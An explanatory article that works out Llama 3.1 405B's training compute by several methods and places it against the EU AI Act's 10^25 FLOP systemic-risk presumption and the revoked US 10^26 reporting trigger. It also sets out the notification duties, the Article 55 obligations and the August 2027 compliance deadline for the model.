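# Llama 3.1 405B and the regulatory thresholds for AI training compute

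## The model and the two thresholds

Llama 3.1 405B is a large language model, a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, translate and write code. Meta released it on 23 July 2024 for anyone to download. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) puts the main stage of the model's training at 3.8×10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

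By then, the European Union and the United States had both set thresholds based on how many such operations went into training an AI model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be among the most capable and to carry "systemic risk". A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models above 10^26 FLOP. Meta's model (the 405B, from here on) fell between the two thresholds.

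| | Training compute | Distance from the 405B |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 times lower |
| The 405B (pre-training) | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | |
| US trigger | 10^26 operations | 2.6 times higher |

On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the 405B sits a little past the midpoint between the two thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that the computation used to train notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, the tenfold increase from the EU threshold to the US threshold takes about twenty months. The 405B is about a year of growth past the EU threshold and a little over eight months short of the US one.

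### What a FLOP count measures

Computers store most numbers that are not whole as floating-point numbers, which have a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving these numbers.

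A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. During training, the computer runs a stretch of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next word fragment with the one that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. Larger models and longer texts require more arithmetic. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used in training.

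FLOP counts operations, but it is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the measure of speed that chip makers advertise. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, which would perform 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Reaching the EU threshold in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips, and the 405B's pre-training would take about 200,000, assuming they ran at full speed throughout, which chips in real training runs do not. The US order limited both quantities, with a threshold of 10^26 operations for models and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster exactly at the second limit, running at full speed, would take eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

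The compute total depends on which stages of training are counted. Developers usually pre-train a model on a huge amount of general text, then post-train it on much smaller and more selective material so that it follows instructions. Meta's figure of 3.8×10^25 covers only pre-training. The EU threshold applies to cumulative training compute, which also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data before release. Including these can only put the 405B further above the EU threshold.

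### Why legislators chose it

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the planned amount of text, and has every reason to do so carefully, because a large run ties up thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. A regulator worried about dangerous models would presumably rather measure danger directly, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and some precautions a regulator might want, such as guarding the weights against theft, have to be in place during training.

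The other reason to use compute is that it tends to rise with capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink in regular patterns, known as scaling laws, as the number of training operations grows. Models with smaller errors tend to do better on useful tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if it is misused, or simply because more people use it. Each of these relationships is loose. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and want regulators to use it only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer testing.

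They also argue that a developer who trims compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model if its methods stay the same, whereas a developer can lower its score on a benchmark without giving up much capability. They add that a cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model, and that a high threshold spares universities and small firms because training compute rises with spending.

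*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimates the cost of training at each of these amounts of compute. Assuming Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their top speed, Clark calculated about $7 million of chip time for 10^25 FLOP and $69 million for 10^26. He then multiplied both figures by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs. On the same assumptions, the 405B would have cost about $26 million, or $40 million with the allowance. That is probably too low, because Clark assumed 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 16-bit. Meta trained the 405B in 16-bit and compressed it to 8-bit only to make it cheaper to run.

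According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the lower threshold of 10^25 was meant to capture the most advanced models, which at that time came from "a handful of companies". Clark expected it to catch more firms than the regulators anticipated, since many companies had already spent over $10 million on a training run and very few had spent $100 million. In recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the legislators call 10^25 an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve.

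### The 405B and its open weights

Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion parameters. Meta released it with updated versions of two smaller models, which have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Meta pre-trained the largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and reports in its release post, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), that it used more than 16,000 H100 chips. The model works with text in at least eight languages and can take in up to 128,000 tokens at a time, roughly the length of a long book.

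The Llama Team also writes that the run took almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model. That model therefore took about 8×10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold, so Meta's largest model went from well below both thresholds to between them in one generation.

In Meta's own tests, the 405B performed about as well as GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 87.3%, against 85.1% for GPT-4 and 89.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta's comparison with its rivals' models deserves some suspicion, but an outside ranking also puts the 405B near the top at its release. On its page *Llama 3.1-405B*, the research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks to rank the model second of the 67 it was tracking at the time of release, and 169th of 248 now.

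Meta published the 405B's weights, whereas those of GPT-4 and Claude are private. The US order defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's outputs. Anyone with the weights, some standard software and enough hardware can run the model. A company that keeps its weights private sells access through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Meta gave up those controls over every copy that others download. Meta calls the 405B "open source". The narrower term "open weights" fits any model whose weights the developer has published, whatever the licence terms.

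People who download the weights can do several things that customers of a private model cannot, or can do only as far as its owner allows:

- run the model on their own machines, without sending any data to Meta;
- continue its training on new material, and so change its behaviour;
- use its outputs to train another, usually smaller, model, a technique known as distillation, which Meta changed its licence to permit.

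Meta published the 405B in two versions, one pre-trained only and one that also went through post-training. Meta trained safety behaviour into the model during post-training, so a downloader who does not want that behaviour can start with the pre-trained version and does not have to remove it.

The model's size limits all this to some extent. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 810 gigabytes, more than any ordinary computer can hold in memory. The 8-bit version needs half as much and fits on a single, expensive server. Meta acknowledges that the model is hard for the average developer to use. But more than 25 partner companies, including Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, had services ready on the day of release, so users could rent the hardware instead of buying it.

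### A presumption and a reporting duty

The EU threshold is part of Regulation 2024/1689, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted in 2024. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and be built into many companies' products) is classified as "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The article's second paragraph presumes such capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission doesn't have to test each model to show that it is powerful. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold through secondary legislation. Systemic risks are large-scale harms, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency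 requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among them. Providers of models in this class must notify the Commission and assess and reduce these risks, in addition to meeting the duties shared by all providers of general-purpose models.

The US threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction to the federal government that the next president can cancel. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, to direct the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on their work on "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The reports were to cover training plans, protection of the weights and safety test results. According to the order's text in the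 Federal Register, a threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations would apply until the Secretary set her own technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. A company that crossed the threshold had to report this information, but the reporting provision did not put the model in a legal class or set a level of safety it had to reach.

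### Dates

The two rules also had different timelines. The EU dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the text of the deadline for older models is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. A letter from President Trump to Congress, published with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), records the revocation.

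| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with the US trigger |
| 23 July 2024 | Meta releases the 405B |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the US order |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including by fines |
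| 2 August 2027 | Compliance deadline for models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

EU legislators deliberately left a year between the start of the duties and the first possible fines. In the original text of the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces it, the chapter on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the article on fines was held back. During that year, the Commission's AI Office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. The Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover and ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model.

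When Meta published the 405B's weights, the US order was in effect, but its threshold was 2.6 times the compute used to train the model, and the AI Act was nine days from entering into force. The US order was revoked six months before the EU duties began, so no company ever had to comply with both thresholds at once. Because Meta released the 405B before August 2025, the deadline for any obligations it has for the model under the AI Act is still ten months away as of October 2026.

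## How the 3.8×10^25 figure is calculated

Meta published the figure without showing its calculation, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives enough detail to redo it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. A developer can work out the operations per token from the model's design and multiply them by the number of tokens, or multiply the speed of the chips by the time they ran. The Commission accepts either method, or any other that the developer believes to be accurate to within 30%. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

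### Counting from the model's design

For a large language model of the standard kind, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. For the 405B, that gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.79×10^25 FLOP

This is so close to Meta's figure that Meta probably used the same formula, or something very near it.

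The European Commission credits the formula to a 2020 paper on scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues but does not explain the 6, which is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Nearly all of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers. To process a token, the computer multiplies each grid by a list of numbers that represents the token at that stage. It multiplies each parameter by one number from the list and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. This "forward pass" produces the model's prediction.

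Training also needs a "backward pass", in which the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. It goes back through the grids and does two calculations at each one. The first passes the error signal back to the previous grid, and the second finds how much each parameter contributed to the error. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter. The forward pass takes two, for a total of six.

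For the 405B, six operations per parameter come to 2.43 trillion operations for every token of training text. Someone who only uses the finished model needs just the forward pass, at 0.81 trillion operations per token. (This matters below, because developers also use models to write training data.)

The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. This is true of the 405B but not of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Meta decided against that design because it wanted training to be as stable as possible.

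The formula also leaves out the operations that compare each token with the other tokens in the text, a step known as attention. These operations multiply tokens by each other rather than by the model's parameters, and their number grows with the length of the text. The Commission treats them as negligible for large models. NVIDIA's instructions for measuring how fast its chips train the 405B give a count of 2.17×10^16 FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens. That is about 2.65 trillion per token, or 9% more than the formula gives, and attention accounts for nearly all of the difference. By NVIDIA's count, training the 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens took about 4.1×10^25 FLOP.

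### Counting from the chips

The hardware method uses a different formula:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is the top speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that speed the chips achieved.

Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips. According to NVIDIA, an H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Meta got about 400 trillion out of each, which it reports as 41% utilisation. Chips lose most of the rest waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips, since each chip can hold only a small part of a model this size. Utilisation fell from 43% on 8,192 chips to 41% on 16,384.

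At 400 trillion operations per second each, 16,384 chips do about 6.6×10^18 operations per second. At that rate, 3.8×10^25 operations take 5.8 million seconds, or about 67 days. Because this duration is derived from Meta's total, it can't confirm that total. The 54 days mentioned in Meta's paper are the period over which the company counted interruptions, not the length of the run. The real run was probably longer than 67 days, because Meta did part of it on 8,192 chips. When the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission tells developers to calculate each period separately and add up the results.

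Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* provides a better check. It is a model card, a data sheet that a developer publishes alongside a model, and it covers the whole Llama 3.1 family despite its title. It lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the 405B. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, so this figure is N × L in different units, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for 78 days.

Multiplying the GPU-hours by 41% of top speed gives about 4.5×10^25 FLOP, nearly a fifth more than Meta's figure. Part of the gap is time when the chips were on but not training. Meta's training job stopped 466 times in the 54-day window, mostly because of faulty hardware. The chips work in step, so one failure can force the whole job to restart. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. The 41% describes the chips' speed while they were training, so the total needs a further reduction of up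 to a tenth, to about 4.0×10^25 FLOP.

The rest of the gap comes from training that Meta's figure seems to omit. After the main stage, Meta trained the model on about 800 billion more tokens, in increasingly long sequences, until it could handle texts of 128,000 tokens. Meta's description suggests these tokens were in addition to the 15.6 trillion. The 6PD formula gives 1.9×10^24 FLOP for them, which raises the count based on the model's design to about 4.0×10^25 as well.

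The agreement between the two methods is reassuring, but they are not fully independent. Under NVIDIA's instructions, developers calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model's design requires by the number the chips could have done in the same time at top speed. Meta's 41% utilisation figure therefore already depends on a count from the model's design. Only the GPU-hours are separate evidence, and they show that Meta ran about as much hardware as a run of this size would need. The model card does not make clear whether those hours include fine-tuning.

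### Operations performed and operations possible

Multiplying the GPU-hours in the model card by the peak speed in NVIDIA's specifications, without allowing for utilisation, gives 1.1×10^26 FLOP, which is above the US threshold. The table shows how much the total changes with the assumptions.

| How the 405B's compute is estimated | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6PD, with 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8×10^25 |
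| 6PD, with the long-text stage added | 4.0×10^25 |
| NVIDIA's count per token, with 15.6 trillion tokens | 4.1×10^25 |
| GPU-hours at 400 trillion FLOP per second, less 10% for lost time | 4.0×10^25 |
| GPU-hours at 41% utilisation | 4.5×10^25 |
| GPU-hours at 50% utilisation | 5.5×10^25 |
| GPU-hours at top speed | 1.1×10^26 |

The 50% in the table is the utilisation that the European Commission assumes in its own worked examples.

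The Commission's formula accounts for utilisation. Counting chips at top speed would instead give a company that used them badly a higher number than one that used them well, even if both ended up with the same model. The formula also counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Precision still matters when calculating from hardware, because an H100's top speed with 8-bit numbers is 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. Using the 8-bit speed for the 405B by mistake would give 2.2×10^26 operations.

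Outsiders are most likely to make such mistakes. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it may not know how efficiently the customer's software used them. If a government relied on cloud companies to flag large training runs, a run like the 405B's could appear to have crossed 10^26 when it had reached less than half of that.

Executive Order 14110 did not specify which count it meant. Its wording suggests operations performed, because only the threshold for computing clusters refers to a theoretical maximum. On that reading, the 405B was below the US threshold for models.

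The order was vaguer about what counts as an operation. Its definition included the word "assignment", which taken literally could cover storing a result. Chips do this constantly, so a literal count might be well above 3.8×10^25. The order was also vaguer about which stages of training to include, with no equivalent of the EU's list of what belongs in the total.

### What belongs in the EU count

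The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, it looks for more than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or to make images or video from text. This count covers only the operations that directly change the parameters. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the Commission uses a cumulative count of all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before release. It gives examples of what does and doesn't count toward this total, and Meta's work on the 405B included most of them.

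| Activity | In the cumulative count? | Example from Meta's work |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | The main run and the long-text stage |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Six rounds of post-training |
| Writing private synthetic data, including data that the developer then discards | Yes | 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, with one kept |
| Training several versions and merging their weights | Yes, all versions | Averages of differently trained versions in post-training |
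| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No | The reward model |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour) | No | Benchmark and safety tests |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No | Small runs to choose the model's size |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | The 405B itself, when Meta used it to improve its smaller models |

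Synthetic data could in principle add more to Meta's figure than any other item. Meta says that models wrote most of its post-training data. For many prompts, Meta had a recent version of the model write 10 to 30 answers, used the reward model to pick the best one, and trained on that. Under the Commission's rule, the compute for all of the answers counts. The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 samples to get 10 good ones and has to include the compute for all 100. But compute spent generating synthetic data that is public does not count, because the Commission thinks nobody could reliably tell such data apart from everything else on the internet.

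Meta has published enough for a rough estimate of the compute used to generate synthetic data and train on it. The model card mentions over 25 million synthetic examples, and the average answer in Meta's fine-tuning data was about 310 tokens long. If the 405B wrote all of those examples and each was the best of 30 attempts, which are generous assumptions, it would have generated about 230 billion tokens. At 0.81 trillion operations per token, that is 1.9×10^23 FLOP. Training on the examples would add about 5×10^22 FLOP per pass, or 3×10^23 if Meta used all of them in each of the six rounds. Generation and six passes of training together come to a little over 1% of the pre-training compute.

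Meta may well have used more post-training compute than this estimate, because it trained several versions of the model at each stage and averaged them, and it repeated some of its best data many times. But even if post-training took ten times the estimate, the cumulative total would be about 4.5×10^25. For the 405B, at least, it makes little difference whether one counts pre-training compute or cumulative compute. It would matter more for a developer that used a larger share of its compute for post-training.

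The Commission also excludes repeated calculations that could inflate compute counts based on hardware use. To save memory, developers often have their chips discard intermediate results in the forward pass and calculate them again in the backward pass. Meta did not do this in the main stage of pre-training, so that stage had no repeated work to subtract.

### The 30% margin

The European Commission allows an overall error of 30% of the reported estimate, partly because a developer may have to make the estimate before training is complete. For Meta's figure, this margin gives a range of 2.7×10^25 to 4.9×10^25, all of which is above the EU threshold and below the US trigger.

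A more inclusive count also stays within the range. The formula underestimates compute mainly because it omits attention. This omission matters much more for the long-text stage than for the main run, because at 128,000 tokens the comparisons between tokens take more operations than the parameters do. Counting attention throughout, assuming the long-text stage ran at its maximum length from start to finish, and adding the estimate for post-training gives a total of about 4.6×10^25. Of the estimates in the first table, only those at 50% utilisation and at top speed fall outside the range, and only the top-speed estimate crosses a threshold.

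The margin of error would matter for a model much closer to the threshold. If an estimate falls between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25, the true value could be above or below 10^25. The Commission expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainty, and for models in this range that documentation could determine which rules apply.

### The 70-billion-parameter model

The 70B, the next largest model in the family, is an example of how much the method can matter. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives:

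6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3×10^24 FLOP

By this method, the 70B model's training compute is a little under two thirds of the EU threshold. Adding 30% would bring it to 8.2×10^24, still clearly below the threshold.

The estimate from GPU-hours is much less clear. Meta's model card gives 7.0 million GPU-hours for the 70B but no utilisation. At the 405B's utilisation of 41%, that comes to 1.0×10^25 FLOP, right on the threshold, and at the 50% used in the Commission's worked examples it comes to 1.2×10^25, which is over it. The two methods would agree at a utilisation of about 25%. Meta does seem to have used its chips less efficiently for the 70B, since the 405B has nearly six times as many parameters and trained on a similar amount of text but took only 4.4 times as many GPU-hours.

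The count from the model's design is better here because it requires only the numbers of parameters and tokens, which Meta has published. GPU-hours alone are not enough to determine whether the 70B model was above the EU threshold.

Synthetic data probably doesn't bring the 70B up to 10^25 FLOP either. Meta used the 405B to improve its smaller models during post-training. The compute used to train the 405B doesn't count toward a smaller model's total in this case, but the compute used to generate text for that model does if the text stays private. The 405B would have had to generate about 4.6 trillion tokens to bring the 70B to that level, nearly a third as many as Meta used for pre-training.

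### A budget fixed in advance

Meta set a compute budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP before designing the 405B, then looked for the best model it could train with that budget.

With a fixed budget, a developer has to trade size against data, because a larger model costs more per token and so can train on less text. To find the best balance, Meta trained a series of small models, with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, on budgets from 6×10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. For each budget, it plotted the models' prediction errors against their size, drew a smooth curve through the points and took the lowest point on the curve as the best size. It then fitted an equation to these results:

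N*(C) = A × C^α

Here C is the compute budget, N* is the best number of training tokens for that budget, and Meta's experiments gave A = 0.29 and α = 0.53. Because α is close to one half, a developer with four times the compute should train a model about twice as large on roughly twice as many tokens.

Meta extended this relationship to 3.8×10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the compute used in its largest experiment, and calculated a best size of 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The experiments had also shown that the curves get flatter as compute increases, so models slightly larger or smaller than the best size perform almost as well. Meta settled on 405 billion parameters and used 15.6 trillion tokens.

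Meta therefore knew before the main run started that it would use more than 10^25 FLOP and well under 10^26. A developer that plans this way can rarely claim to have crossed a threshold unexpectedly. This matters under the AI Act because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duty to notify can begin as soon as a developer knows that its model will meet the threshold.

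## What the EU rule asks of a model above 10^25

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It set duties according to an AI product's purpose, with strict ones for software that screens job applicants and almost none for spam filters. People used ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, for almost anything, so the model behind it had no obvious place in the draft. In June 2023 the European Parliament called for duties on the developers of all general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy objected that autumn and wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

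The negotiators reached a compromise on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. Every developer of a general-purpose model would have light duties, and developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, would have heavier ones.

The Act gives no calculation for this number. The negotiators seem to have picked a level just below the best models of the day. In its notes on the deal, the Commission named OpenAI's GPT-4 and, probably, Google's Gemini as the models above it. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2×10^25 FLOP. When the deal was reached, President Biden's order, which set a threshold ten times higher, was less than six weeks old, and no developer had publicly reported a model trained with that much compute.

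The 10^25 threshold marked a position relative to other models, not a level at which anyone had shown that models become dangerous. The Act's definitions are also relative. The European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact. This will matter if Meta contests the 405B's status.

### From presumption to designation

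At 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the 405B falls under the presumption in Article 51(2) regardless of its benchmark scores. A model can also qualify on its measured capabilities, but only once the Commission specifies the tests, which it had not done when it published its guidelines in July 2025. That left compute as the only test developers could apply to a model they had trained from scratch.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, the notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. Meta could write most of this from its own paper. The company would report 3.8×10^25 FLOP for the main run, or about 4.0×10^25 with the long-text stage and post-training included.

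The notice is not an application. A developer does not need the Commission's approval to train or release a model above the threshold.

With the notice, the provider may also argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission wants arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, size and the tools it can use. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file.

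The provider has to carry out all the duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end on the day it tells the provider.

The Commission does not accept a developer's safeguards as grounds for exempting a model. Meta could not rely on the 405B's safety training or on Llama Guard 3, the filter model it released at the same time. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to reduce, so it counts them toward the developer's duty to reduce risk.

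If a provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative. The provider's duties then date back to when the model crossed the threshold, and the Commission can also fine the provider for failing to notify. The maximum fine of 3% of annual revenue would be close to $5 billion for Meta, based on its 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion. Not notifying would make little sense for the 405B, since Meta has published the model's training compute.

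The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. The duties then start only when it informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months.

### The duties

Articles 53 and 54 apply to every general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Developers who publish their weights can be exempt from some of the duties in Articles 53 and 54, but only if their model does not have systemic risk. The European Commission lists the duties in its general FAQ, and the table gives an example of each for the 405B.

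| Duty | Article | Example for the 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | 53 | A file on the model's design, data, compute and energy use, which the AI Office can request |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | 53 | A note telling a medical software firm what the model can do, where it fails and how to integrate it |
| Copyright policy | 53 | Rules for what Meta does when a newspaper refuses to let AI developers use its articles |
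| Public summary of the training data | 53 | An account of where the 15.6 trillion tokens came from |
| Representative in the EU | 54 | Meta's Irish subsidiary, which could act as the AI Office's contact |
| Model evaluation | 55 | Documented attempts to get the model to help plan a biological attack |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | 55 | An analysis of what people could do with a copy whose refusals they have removed, and steps to reduce the harm |
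| Incident reporting | 55 | A report to the AI Office if criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers |
| Cybersecurity | 55 | Protection for Meta's training cluster and for any weights it has not released |

Meta has already published much of the technical documentation, including the model's architecture and the 30.84 million GPU-hours used for training. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips consumed up to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours of energy, not counting cooling and other equipment.

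Meta's paper describes at length how the company filtered and deduplicated its training text, but Meta says little about where the text came from, except that the sources were publicly available. The public summary of training data would probably require Meta to disclose the most new information.

The duties in Article 55 fit a model with published weights less well. The Commission expects providers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which in its view begins with the large pre-training run and lasts as long as people use the model. If Meta tested the 405B again in 2027 and found a new danger, it could publish a warning, a better filter or a safer version, but it couldn't change the copies people downloaded in 2024.

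Meta would have a similar problem with incident reporting. The European Commission counts an incident as serious if the model leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the harms listed in the Act, including deaths and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Meta has no records of how the model is used on other people's machines, so it would often have to learn of an incident from the police, the victims or the press.

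The cybersecurity duty exists largely to prevent the theft of model weights, which the Commission also counts as a serious incident. Theft is no longer a concern for the published versions of the 405B, but the duty still covers protecting the official download from tampering and securing Meta's data centres and unreleased versions. The duty would have mattered most before Meta released the weights on 23 July 2024, but the Act did not yet apply then.

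Providers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures that the Commission treats as adequate. Meta has refused to sign it. A provider that hasn't signed has to show compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. The Commission warns that these providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

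### What Meta has to do before August 2027

The AI Act doesn't ban models above 10^25 FLOP, and it was not yet in force when Meta released the 405B in July 2024. Europeans could download the weights immediately, and Meta's licence names the company's Irish subsidiary as the licensor for users in the European Economic Area. Some press reports that month wrongly claimed that the Act barred the model from Europe. They may have confused it with a coming multimodal model, able to process images as well as text, which Meta had said the week before the release that it would withhold from the EU.

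A free download can count as placing a model on the EU market, so the 405B has been on that market since July 2024. The transition rule for older models in Article 111(3) (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) therefore gives Meta until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this date to a model's whole lifecycle, including the provider's own later work on it, so the deadline would probably stay the same if Meta fine-tuned the 405B again and released the result in 2026.

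Meta may not have to change the model itself. The European Commission's guidelines exempt providers of older models from retraining and "unlearning" (altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data). The exemption applies only if the provider cannot undo its past actions, information about the training data is missing, or recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider has to disclose and justify each case in its copyright policy and its data summary.

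If a newspaper had reserved its rights in 2023 and later found that Meta trained the 405B on its articles, the sure way to remove them would be to retrain the model without them, which would cost tens of millions of dollars. Meta would very likely qualify for the exception, but it would have to admit publicly that the articles were in the training data.

The exception seems to be mainly about copyright, because providers record these cases in their copyright documents. The guidelines don't clearly say whether it would also protect a provider that could reduce a systemic risk only by retraining.

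*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It also rewrote Article 111(2), on high-risk systems, and added a fourth paragraph to Article 111, but it did not change Article 111(3), which sets the 405B's deadline. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it left Articles 51 to 55 as they were and changed only the procedure for assessing codes of practice.

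The new fourth paragraph could affect products built on the 405B. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificial, and the new paragraph gives providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company selling a chatbot that runs on the 405B might therefore have a deadline eight months before Meta's.

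Meta probably doesn't have to notify the Commission about Llama 3.1 405B before August 2027, though no official text says so directly. The August 2027 deadline in Article 111(3) covers "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", and notification is one of them. The Commission's help-desk FAQ says the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025. The law firm Simmons & Simmons reads the provision the same way in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*. The Commission's guidelines also told providers that had trained, were training or were planning a model with systemic risk to notify within two weeks of 2 August 2025, but only if they meant to release the model after that date.

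The Commission has been able to take decisions under Article 52 since August 2025, and it could argue that a short notice about a published compute figure does not need a two-year transition. It could also try to designate the 405B now, although Article 111(3) would presumably still delay the duties that follow.

The exact deadline is also unclear. Two weeks from the day the duty begins to apply would be 16 August 2027, but Article 111(3) requires compliance by 2 August, so Meta would be safer treating 2 August as the last day.

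### The same model, trained today

If a company decided in October 2026 to train an exact copy of the 405B and release it in Europe, it would have no transition period, and the Commission could fine it from the start.

The company would have to notify the European Commission before training began, or at about that time, because developers plan their compute in advance, as Recital 112 of the Act explains. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate their cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts. A company that fixed its compute budget first, as Meta did, would know that it was going to cross 10^25 when it approved the budget, and its two-week notification period would begin then.

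The two-week notification period starts when the company knows its model will cross the threshold, not when training starts. A company that approved a budget on Monday and began training on Friday could notify after training had begun and still be on time. But designing a model of this size takes longer than four days, so the company would probably know earlier.

The run itself would cross the threshold much later. At six operations per parameter per token:

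10^25 ÷ (6 × 405 billion) ≈ 4.1 trillion tokens

Llama 3.1 405B would reach 10^25 FLOP after processing 26% of the 15.6 trillion tokens in its training run. By NVIDIA's count, which includes attention, it would take 3.8 trillion tokens, or 24%. With 16,384 chips working at the speed Meta reported, the model would reach 10^25 FLOP on the eighteenth day of a run lasting about 67 days.

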